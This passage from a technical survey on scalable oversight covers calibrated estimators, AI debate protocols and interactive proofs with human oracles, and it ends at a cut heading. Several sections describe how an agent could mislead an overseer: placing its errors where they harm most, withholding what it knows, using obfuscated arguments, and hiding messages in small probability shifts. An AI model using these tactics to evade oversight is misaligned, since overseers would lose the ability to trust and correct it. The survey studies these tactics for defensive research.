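The two definitions are almost equivalent, for the same reason that the repair loop stops. Suppose that $S$ has values between −1 and 1 and the expectation in the second condition is $c$. Replacing $P$ by $P-cS$ then lowers the squared error by at least $c^2$. If no estimator can lower it by more than $\varepsilon$, $|c|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. An estimator within 0.0001 of the lowest possible squared error therefore leaves every adversary with an advantage of at most 0.01. In the other direction, an estimator that defeats every adversary is optimal, without the square-root loss. Unlike the simulator in the regularity lemma, the estimator is in the same class as its adversaries, because a program that combines a fixed number of polynomial-time programs still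 runs in polynomial time.

Suppose an agent picks a secret $x$ and applies a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. It publishes the output along with a random string $y$, then asks the overseer whether the number of positions where $x$ and $y$ both have a 1 is odd. The agent can answer at once because it knows $x$, but Kosoy and Appel prove that always assigning probability 1/2 is optimal for the overseer.

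Optimal estimates are also essentially unique, in that the average squared difference between two optimal estimators for the same problem tends to zero as $k$ grows. Calibration alone does not ensure such agreement. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day, because each forecast is right on average over a different set of days. In this sense the theory determines which probability a polynomial-time overseer should adopt, although only on average and for large $k$.

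The estimator also remains optimal on any share $\alpha$ of the questions selected by a polynomial-time procedure, though its error can be up to $1/\alpha$ times as large. This result requires giving the estimator a little advice, a short string worked out in advance for each $k$. The guarantee still doesn't cover an agent that asks only about digits of π that are 7s, because its selection rule takes more computation than the estimator has.

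For some problems, no optimal estimator exists without advice, because there may always be a slightly slower program that does better. But one exists if somebody can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers. In the secret-string example, the overseer can do this by picking its own $x$ and $y$. Given a time limit $K$, the estimator generates on the order of $(\log K)^2$ solved questions, tries every program up to a length proportional to $\log K$ on them, and uses the most accurate one on the new question. The theorem allows the excess error to shrink as slowly as $1/\log K$, and at that rate, halving the excess error requires squaring the time limit.

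### Forecasts when there is no distribution

A deployed agent's claims may not come from any fixed distribution, and the agent may choose them with the overseer's earlier forecasts in mind. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, give a method for this setting. In each round $t$ the forecaster sees some information $x_t$, announces a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and then learns the outcome $y_t$. Nothing restricts how the information and outcomes arise. After $T$ rounds, the method guarantees for every test $f$ in the class that

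$$\Bigl|\sum_{t\le T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t,p_t,y_t)\bigr]-\sum_{t\le T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\bigr]\Bigr|\le O\bigl(\sqrt{T}\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde y_t$ is an outcome simulated from the forecast, and $p_t$ is a summary of the forecast that is available to the test. The average gap per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is about the best a forecaster could do if the outcomes came from its own forecasts.

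The underlying technique, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in 2005, is easiest to follow for yes-or-no outcomes. Describe each round by a vector $\Phi(x_t,p_t)$ of length at most 1 that varies continuously with the forecast $p_t$, and let the tests be weighted sums of its entries. The forecaster keeps a running total of its past errors,

$$R_{t-1}=\sum_{s<t}(y_s-p_s)\,\Phi(x_s,p_s),$$

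and looks for a forecast $p_t$ at which $R_{t-1}\cdot\Phi(x_t,p_t)=0$. If this product is positive for every possible forecast, it announces 1, and if it is always negative, it announces 0. Either way, $(y_t-p_t)\,R_{t-1}\cdot\Phi(x_t,p_t)$ cannot be positive whatever the outcome, so the squared length of $R$ grows by at most 1 per round. After $T$ rounds its length is at most $\sqrt{T}$. A test whose weights form a vector of length 1 then has an average gap of at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. Logical inductors use a similar trick to set prices at which no trader profits.

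Earlier methods for richer outcomes had to check tests one by one, which limited how many they could handle. Farina and Perdomo's method works for certain infinite classes of tests and for outcomes with many parts, in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of rounds. One example is simulating daily rainfall in all fifty US states. The simulated rainfall matches the real rainfall in each state's average and in how rainfall in different states varies together, under every test that weights days by a linear function of the weather data. Another example is predicting the next word or word fragment in a text.

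The tests must still vary smoothly with the forecast. If the agent picks a 7 exactly when the overseer's forecast is below 50%, forecasts just above and just below 50% can pass every smooth test, but a test with a sharp cut-off there would show that each forecast was on the wrong side of 50%.

### Errors the tests cannot see

All these guarantees limit a test's advantage over the whole population, so small groups get little protection. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the claims, its average prediction can be off by up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a predictor may be completely wrong about 1% of the claims. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) make a similar point about the usual measure of accuracy in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. A self-driving car that misjudges 1% of road scenes may make all its mistakes on parked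 vehicles and none on fallen leaves. They recommend choosing tests that detect the errors that matter, which can take less data than being accurate everywhere. But the overseer must know in advance which errors matter and set $\varepsilon$ well below the share of cases in which they occur.

The overseer also needs true outcomes. According to Hu and colleagues, the number of cases with known outcomes that Dwork and colleagues' method needs is of order

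$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of tests and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. Apart from a constant factor, a million tests with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$ call for about 3.4 million outcomes. Going from a million tests to a billion adds only about a third to this, but halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by more than sixteen. As with Collina and colleagues' method, however many outcomes the overseer collects, they support the predictor only on claims like those that somebody could settle.

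Even with unlimited data, a predictor can pass every test the board has the compute to run and still be wrong about every claim. Suppose half of all claims are true, no such test can tell which, and the agent knows the truth about each. If the agent announces 0 for every true claim and 1 for every false one, a board that sees only claims and outcomes finds nothing wrong, because it can predict neither the announcements nor the truth. With sample access, the board also sees the predictions and catches the error at once, since none of the claims with a prediction of 1 is true. But a predictor that says 0.5 for every claim, an example from Dwork and colleagues, passes even with sample access, and it is off by a half every time. As Hu and colleagues note, the largest advantage equals the average distance between prediction and truth only if the class contains every possible test, however much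 computation it takes.

Such predictions can still be good enough to act on. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and their average loss will be exactly what the forecasts imply. An overseer with calibrated probabilities can likewise decide which claims to act on and know its average loss in advance, but not which decisions will be mistakes.

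The overseer cannot conclude that the agent has told it everything. An agent that knows which claims are true passes every test if it correctly reports 0 or 1 for each claim, and it also passes if it reports 0.5 every time. Once the outcomes are known, the squared error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. But an overseer that sees only the 0.25 cannot tell whether the agent is withholding what it knows or also cannot answer the question.

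The agent can also choose which claims it gets wrong. It might assign a probability of 0.9 to a hundred claims, ninety of them true, and make sure the ten false ones are those where a mistake would harm the overseer most. The overseer expects ten mistakes and gets ten, so counting mistakes does not expose the problem. A test that sorted claims by how much harm a mistake would do could expose it, but only if the overseer can work out that harm.

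## Debate with probability estimates

An overseer that cannot work out which mistakes would harm it can ask a second strong system to look for them. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which won. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may get the right answer to a question too hard for the judge alone.

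In debate, the debaters take turns making arguments and counterarguments, and the judge only has to assess the finished exchange. This is easier than coming up with the arguments, just as a spectator who couldn't find one good move in a game of Go can still see who has won at the end. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Barnes and Christiano later added cross-examination, which extends debate to NEXP, a class whose problems can have exponentially long solutions.

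Perfect play may take exponential computation, which no real debater has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that the honest debater has this much computation. The first debater writes out every step of a computation, and wherever the computation calls for human judgement, it predicts what a human would say. The second debater points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

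*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Someone has to judge whether each study has clear flaws. If there are a thousand studies, the AI predicts how a person would judge each one, its opponent disputes one prediction, and a person looks at that study.

The first debater must write out the whole argument in steps a human can judge. An AI system may reach its answer in a few steps using learned shortcuts, while the version a human can judge is too long even for the AI to write. Recursive debate avoids writing it all out by expanding only the steps in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each takes 1,000 smaller ones. The full version has a million steps. If the second debater disputes one large step and the first expands only that one, they need about 2,000.

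### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate works only if the second debater can tell which step to dispute. In 2020 Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent this, a tactic that had come up in debate experiments. She called it the obfuscated arguments problem and gave an example about prime numbers.

Let $x$ be the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Alice, the first debater, claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the range in which a factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains one. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. Bob disputes one claim, and Alice divides that interval into ten again. After about 308 rounds a single number is left, and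 the judge can check by division whether it is a factor. About $9\times10^{307}$ numbers have the right size and only two of them are factors, so if Bob has to guess, Alice is practically certain to win.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses letting Bob challenge Alice with related problems that he has built around known solutions. For example, he might multiply two primes he has chosen and ask her which intervals contain them. If she can't answer, her claims about the factors of $x$ shouldn't be trusted either. This approach works for some kinds of problems but not others.

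*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem of the first version.

### The protocol round by round

Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob only says how probable he thinks they are. A debate has $d$ levels, with $q$ subclaims at each, and a fixed rule computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The number $\rho > 1$ measures how sensitive this rule may be to errors.

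1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$.
2. Round $k$ starts with a claim to which Bob has given probability $p$. Alice says whether $p$ is too low ($s=1$), too high ($s=-1$) or about right ($s=0$), and breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
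3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A trusted draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into an answer $m$ to the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice earns $s(m-p)/\rho^k$, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, with the probability that Bob has just given it.
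6. The rounds count down from $k=d$. At $k=0$ a human judges the remaining claim. Alice earns $s(o-p)$, where $o$ is the human's answer, and Bob again loses the same amount.

The reward in step 4 measures whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose Alice has written a program and Bob gives it a 30% chance of being correct. Alice says this is too low and lists five tests the program passes. If Bob's probabilities for the tests imply an 80% chance that the program is correct, Alice earns an average of 0.5 times the weight for that round. Bob can avoid this loss by also lowering his probabilities that the program passes the tests. Alice then picks the test he has underrated most, and the debate continues until it reaches something a person can check, such as what one function returns on one input. Alice has to supply the evidence for this last claim without seeing the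 rest of the debate, so she cannot adapt it to what was said earlier.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into $q$ subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can find it. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to pick one, and he is usually wrong. In debate with probability estimates, he can say that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it. With ten subclaims, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates still imply that the main claim is false, so he has not contradicted himself.

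Alice now has to find a subclaim on which Bob is wrong in a direction she can name. If she picks one blindly, it is probably true, and Bob's 90% is too low by only $1/q$, or 0.1. If a human judged that subclaim at once and Alice had said "too low", her average reward would be

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1q\Bigr)\cdot\frac1q-\frac1q\cdot\Bigl(1-\frac1q\Bigr)=0 .$$

Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9. She does no better by saying "too high".

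Alice can obfuscate again by breaking the chosen subclaim into ten more. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that this branch contains the flaw, so he splits it evenly and gives each new subclaim a 1% chance of being false. If Alice has picked a true one, his error is $1/q^2$, or 0.01. After six levels it is one in a million. In the prime number debate, Bob can therefore run the Miller–Rabin test, give Alice's claim a probability of zero and spread his doubt evenly over her intervals, without finding a factor.

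Alice would profit if she knew where the flaw was. But the theory allows Bob to query Alice's strategy when he computes his probabilities, so he can use whatever she can find. His probabilities only need to satisfy a version of outcome indistinguishability limited to the tests Alice can run.

### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness half of the theorem concerns an Alice who can answer every subclaim she raises. It also requires her argument to be $\rho$-stable. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims of some claim, and let $z'$ be random answers such that each is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may depend on one another in any way. The argument is $\rho$-stable if at every claim the debate could reach, and for every $\varepsilon$,

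$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the rule gives a different result on } z' \text{ than on } z\bigr]\le\rho\,\varepsilon .$$

If each of the two conditions fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, then on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions Alice can secure an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however much computation Bob has.

To see why, suppose $\rho=2$ and $d=6$. The correct answer is yes, but Bob assigns it probability zero, so Alice loses her initial reward of 1/128. To stay consistent, Bob must give the subclaims probabilities that make the main claim false. By stability, at least one of these must be off by 1/2 or more. Alice picks the one with the largest error. At the next level some probability must be off by at least 1/4, and after six levels by at least 1/64. The human then reveals the truth, and Bob loses 1/64.

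Bob could return to the truth earlier, but he would then contradict his previous answer. If he does so when his error is 1/8, the weight for that round is also 1/8, and he again loses 1/64. Because the weights grow, he loses at least 1/64 wherever he gives up the lie. Lying saved him only 1/128, so he does better to be honest.

The soundness half covers every strategy Alice might use, including unstable arguments and obfuscation. For any $\eta>0$, some Bob of limited size keeps her average payoff over the questions to at most

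$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta .$$

With $\rho=2$ and $d=6$, an Alice who is right on 90% of questions gets an average payoff of at most $0.9/128+\eta$, while an honest and competent Alice gets about 1/128. Training that rewards Alice by her payoff therefore favours right answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a statement about trained systems. Suppose Alice chooses a strategy first, Bob responds as well as he can, and neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, provided that her arguments are answerable on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions and stable on all but a fraction of the same size. For 95% accuracy with $\rho=2$ and $d=6$, each condition may fail on at most one question in 12,800.

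This is an average over questions, so it gives the overseer a reason to trust Alice's answers in general but does not establish whether any particular answer can be trusted. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Its guarantees hold in the worst case, and in its equilibrium each debater plays a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does.

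### Which arguments are stable

An argument that needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true is as unstable as an argument can be. Suppose an honest Alice supports a true claim with five true subclaims, all essential. Bob says that exactly one of the five is false and gives each an 80% chance of being true. His probabilities imply that the main claim is certainly false, although each is off by only 0.2. If he repeats this at each level, his error after six levels is $1/5^6$, or 0.000064. If the protocol runs with $\rho=2$, he has avoided a loss of 1/128, or 0.0078, and loses almost nothing when the human exposes him.

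The protocol rejects this argument for the same reason it rejects an obfuscated one. Bob gives the same probabilities whether one subclaim is false or none is, so the protocol cannot tell the two arguments apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety, but some true claims will fail because Alice knows only unstable arguments for them. We could raise $\rho$ to 5, which makes the honest argument stable enough, but Alice's guaranteed payoff then drops from 1/128 to $1/5^7$, or 1/78,125, which leaves little signal for training.

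Arguments with redundant support are more robust. Suppose a claim holds if most of five subclaims are true, and four of them are. Bob has to make two of those four fail to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

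Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter to an overseer have stable arguments.

### The overseer's second strong system

The human in this protocol answers one question at the end, and Bob does most of the work of keeping Alice honest. The theorem allows him a circuit of size

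$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits and each component of the circuit may query Alice. The exponential factor comes from the $2^q$ combinations of answers that Bob has to consider. For $q=5$, $2^{3q}$ is 32,768, and for $q=10$ it is 1,073,741,824. A single round therefore cannot weigh a hundred studies. Alice would have to arrange them in small groups, which adds levels to the debate.

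Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true in the sense that his circuit is only polynomially larger for a fixed number of subclaims. But his circuit can still be very large, because $\eta$ must be small compared with Alice's reward. With $q=5$, $d=6$, $\rho=2$ and 95% accuracy, $\eta$ is 0.01/128, and the formula gives a circuit size of about $10^{15}$ per bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. Writing out the full argument would take far less work, since it has only $5^6=15{,}625$ claims at its lowest level. Under these bounds, the protocol can save work only if $\rho^2$ is below $q$ and the argument is extremely long. The bounds are only upper limits, though, so a trained Bob might need far less computation.

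The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not how to build him. Its proof uses a repair loop like the one for predictors, with Alice supplying the tests, but nobody can run the loop because each correction requires the true answers. Training has to find Bob instead. Because he has to suit a particular Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

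They add that Alice's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. But if Bob is too weak or badly trained, Alice may earn a high payoff with wrong answers, and the human has no independent way to notice. An overseer who trusts Alice because of her payoff therefore needs reason to believe that Bob is close to the best possible opponent for her.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play this game and found that they can settle on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or on equilibria in which their messages carry no information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes equilibria with a strong Bob, but it is evidence that ordinary gradient-based training may not reach one.

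### Evidence that fails together

Suppose Alice claims that a new AI system is safe because most of ten research papers support this, and each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the papers fail independently, the chance that at least five are wrong, leaving no longer a majority in support, is about 0.16%. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. The worst case is 20%, which occurs when the papers form two groups of five, each group has a 10% chance of failing together, and the two groups never fail at the same time.

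In all three cases, each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. Bob can describe any of these cases because he gives probabilities to combinations of answers. But Alice pursues only one paper per round, and only that paper's probability carries over to the next round. The human may judge a detail of one experiment without ever considering whether the ten papers would be wrong together.

The stability condition allows for every such dependence. In a stable argument of this kind, all ten papers are sound and $\rho$ is 2, so 10% errors on each can overturn the conclusion with probability at most 20%. An overseer can use that figure without knowing how the papers are related. The 0.16% figure requires independence, which the protocol never checks.

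Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this is a general problem for plans to have AI systems do safety research. In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers that each give evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. They say existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine subclaims whose uncertainties are correlated. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, but a safety assessment has to weigh many uncertain results against one another.

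Such dependence can be hard to find. It may exist within a group of papers even if no two of them are correlated, as with the device whose three bits always add up to an even number. It can also appear suddenly. If the successor learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that ruled this out will be wrong at the same time. We might ask an agent to select a few decisive papers, but then we would have to trust its selection.

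Bowkis and colleagues also point out that AI agents share weights, training data and training methods, which makes their errors more alike than those of human researchers. The same is true of Alice and Bob if both come from one model. If Alice, Bob and the human all accept a false assumption, it will survive the debate, because nobody will dispute it and the final judgement will reflect it.

### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

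The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle whose answers are correct by definition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the requirements for debate to supply the right training signal, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask how debaters learn what the judge will accept. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. The first debater proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge says which answer the exchange supports. The debaters know only a set of ways the judge might decide, and they never see the true answers.

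Lechner and colleagues construct cases in this model where debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters choose their arguments to find out how the judge decides. But an overseer wants competition because it may not be able to trust two cooperating systems.

A few wrong verdicts from the judge can also cause many more mistakes by the learner. For every constant $d$ above 1 (here $d$ counts mistakes, not levels), there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of $dk$ if the judge errs in $k$ rounds. With $d=10$ and $k=100$, that is about a thousand mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers but some are corrupted, it makes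 at most $k$ mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly than $k$. Lechner and colleagues' judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so their result does not directly apply to a protocol that rewards the accuracy of probabilities, but it shows that we cannot assume a 1% error rate in human judgements will lead to a 1% error rate in what the debaters learn.

Most experiments on debate use simpler protocols without probability estimates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, which separates the effect of the debate from what they already knew. It reports that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models. This is encouraging for a human overseer, but it counts against using a small, well-understood program as the judge.

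According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive results for debate come from experiments in which the debaters can read a reference text but the judge cannot. A debater can give such a judge the missing information by quoting the text. The overseer lacks computing power rather than information, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether debate would help it.

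Few studies use debate to train models rather than to help a judge with existing models. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, training may make models persuasive faster than it makes them accurate.

### True but selective arguments

Debaters can choose among true arguments even when the debate always reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what an agent can do with this freedom. It might choose which correct points to make, and how to frame and order them, so that the judge comes to believe something about a question outside the debate.

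Their formal example uses the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain human judgements. At each step the first debater states a probability, and a random draw settles the step. The judge rejects a disputed probability only if it appears to be off by more than a small margin, which is 1/600 for a computation of a certain standard sensitivity. The first debater can therefore shift its probabilities slightly up to signal one message and slightly down to signal another, and still win.

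A shift of 1/600 from an even chance cannot be detected in a single draw. Over a million draws, however, it produces about 1,667 extra 1s, while the typical random variation is about 500. Holland and colleagues prove that the information leaked this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the judge's record contains the whole message, even if the judge doesn't notice it.

As a partial remedy, they let the second debater test for small errors that persist over a stretch of rounds. This narrows the range of biases that a winning debater can use, but it gives the judge more work and limits only this way of passing messages. Prover-estimator debate gives Alice even more choice, because she decides how to break up each claim and which subclaim to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the possibility of hiding information in the subclaims as an open problem. An honest answer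 may therefore come with an argument that is correct in everything the judge checks but still carries a hidden message, like the cat picture.

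## Proofs a weak verifier can check without a trustworthy prover

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that debate works only if the two debaters are equally capable and have the right incentives, and one of them tells the truth. An overseer that cannot count on these conditions has to check a single prover that may lie whenever it gains by lying.

### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier, which tosses coins to choose its questions. Here the verifier is the overseer. An honest prover can convince the overseer of any true claim (completeness), and no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability (soundness). That probability depends only on the overseer's coin tosses, so the guarantee holds for every claim, including any the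 prover picks. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that debate also covers.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "$x$ or $y$" becomes $g(x,y)=x+y-xy$. Suppose a prover claims that all four combinations of $x$ and $y$ make this true, when only three do. The overseer asks for the formula $h(x)=g(x,0)+g(x,1)$ and checks that $h(0)+h(1)$ equals the claimed 4. The correct formula, $x+1$, gives 3, so the prover has to send a different one, such as $2x+1$. Two different lines meet at most once, and these meet at $x=0$. The overseer picks a random number below a million, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, but $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=5+1=6$, so the overseer knows the prover's formula is false. With more variables, the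 two parties repeat this step for each variable, and the overseer then evaluates the original formula at one random point instead of at every combination of true and false.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Suppose instead that the computation includes a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair, and that $x$ records whether the clause contains a certain term. The person can judge the clause with the term ($x=1$) or without it ($x=0$), but the overseer's check also requires the person's answer at $x=5$, which doesn't describe any clause. The arithmetic works only if we can write down the computation's inner workings, and nobody can do that for a person's judgement.

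Theorists treat human judgement as an oracle. A result relativizes if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chang, Chor and colleagues showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False* (1994) that the two classes differ when all parties can query a random oracle. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE does relativize, because the debaters' moves work the same way whether or not the final check calls an oracle.

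Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute concluded that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues adopt this rule. Irving and Marshall call the rule only a heuristic and do not define exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. They would welcome an application that broke it, since techniques that don't relativize are often stronger. The rule applies only where the verifier is a person or something equally hard to write down. A result that relativizes may not be enough, because an oracle that both sides can query represents the limits of human intuition but not of machine intuition.

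No method that works for every oracle can replace IP = PSPACE. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that for every running time $t$, some $t$-step computations with a random oracle require the verifier to make a number of oracle queries proportional to $t$. This is true even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the protocol only has to catch provers with limited computing power. Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved similar results for proofs that must withstand provers with unlimited computing power.

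For example, suppose a computation asks the oracle 1,000 fixed yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even, and the overseer can ask only ten of them. A dishonest prover picks one of the 1,000 questions at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest prover. Its claim would be true if the oracle had given that answer, so by completeness the overseer accepts unless it asks the altered question. The prover's messages don't reveal which question that is, because a random oracle with one answer reversed looks like any other random oracle. The overseer therefore has a 10 in 1,000 chance of asking it, and accepts a false claim about 99% of the time. The dishonest prover needs hardly any more computing power than an honest one.

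### Computations that survive some wrong answers

In this example, one wrong answer in 1,000 reverses the result. Chen and colleagues study less fragile computations. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 600 of 1,000 judgements are "yes", changing any 99 judgements still leaves a "yes" majority, so the verdict is robust for $\varepsilon=0.099$.

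Suppose the prover has a list of oracle answers that leads to the output it claims. If that output is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be wrong. The overseer picks entries at random and puts the same questions to the oracle itself. The probability that $t$ checks all miss the wrong answers is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t\le e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, 22 checks miss with probability at most 0.32, 60 checks with probability at most 0.05, and 270 checks with probability below one in a million. These figures are the same whether the list has a thousand answers or a billion.

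The argument assumes the list stays fixed while the overseer checks it. But the list may be too long to send, so the prover keeps it, and a dishonest prover could make up each entry when asked for it. It would then answer every spot check correctly and still claim a false output.

Chen and colleagues prevent this in several ways. In the simplest case, no question to the oracle depends on an earlier answer. The two parties then run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the overseer reads a few entries of a long list and can tell if the list is far from every acceptable one. Here the list contains the oracle's answers, and it is acceptable if it leads to the claimed output. If that output is false, robustness ensures that the true list is far from every acceptable list. The prover then fails the proof if it supplies true entries, and if it supplies false ones, the overseer catches it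 by asking the oracle. The prover must also show that it worked out the questions correctly. An ordinary interactive proof suffices for this because working out the questions doesn't involve the oracle.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the parties repeat the procedure for each level of questions. The prover first sends a checksum of each level's list, which stops it from switching between several lists that are all close to the true one.

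A more efficient version uses cryptography. The prover sends a short fingerprint of the whole list and proves that some list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. It then reveals $2/\varepsilon$ random entries (40 when $\varepsilon=0.05$) for the overseer to check. The fingerprint commits the prover to one list only if the prover cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint.

The table compares the protocols for a fixed probability of error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The computation has $n$ bits of input and $\ell$ oracle questions in $d$ levels, and $D$ is its depth, the length of its longest chain of steps.

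| Setting | Catches | Oracle queries | Overseer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | any prover | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n$ |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | any prover | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n)$ |
| Robust, with a fingerprint | polynomial-time provers | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon+n$ |
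| Low-degree oracle, any computation | polynomial-time provers | 1 | $n$ |

With a million questions, a depth of 20 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the term $\varepsilon\ell D$ is a million steps, so the overseer saves human judgements but little computation. It can reduce the computation by lowering $\varepsilon$ and using more judgements, because a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates fewer. If it runs the first protocol with $\varepsilon=0.00022$, its work falls to about 9,000 steps plus the time to read the input, but it needs about 4,500 judgements instead of about 20.

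The protocol for low-degree oracles doesn't need robustness, but it requires the oracle $O$ to be a low-degree polynomial that can also be queried at points other than its ordinary inputs. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that encodes its questions and a polynomial $F$ that encodes the answers, then proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The overseer picks a random point $u$ and makes one query to check that $F(u)=O(G(u))$. Suppose there are a million questions, the oracle has degree 100, and there are $2^{128}$ possible points. If any answer is wrong, $F(u)$ and $O(G(u))$ are equal for at most $10^8$ points, so the check misses the error with probability below $10^{-30}$.

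Chen and colleagues note that a standard construction can turn any database, such as a copy of the web, into such an oracle. But the overseer's single query will almost certainly fall between the database's real entries, and computing the value there generally requires the whole database, so someone the overseer trusts has to do it. A person cannot serve as the oracle, for the same reason that nobody could judge the clause at $x=5$.

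### Rewinding the prover

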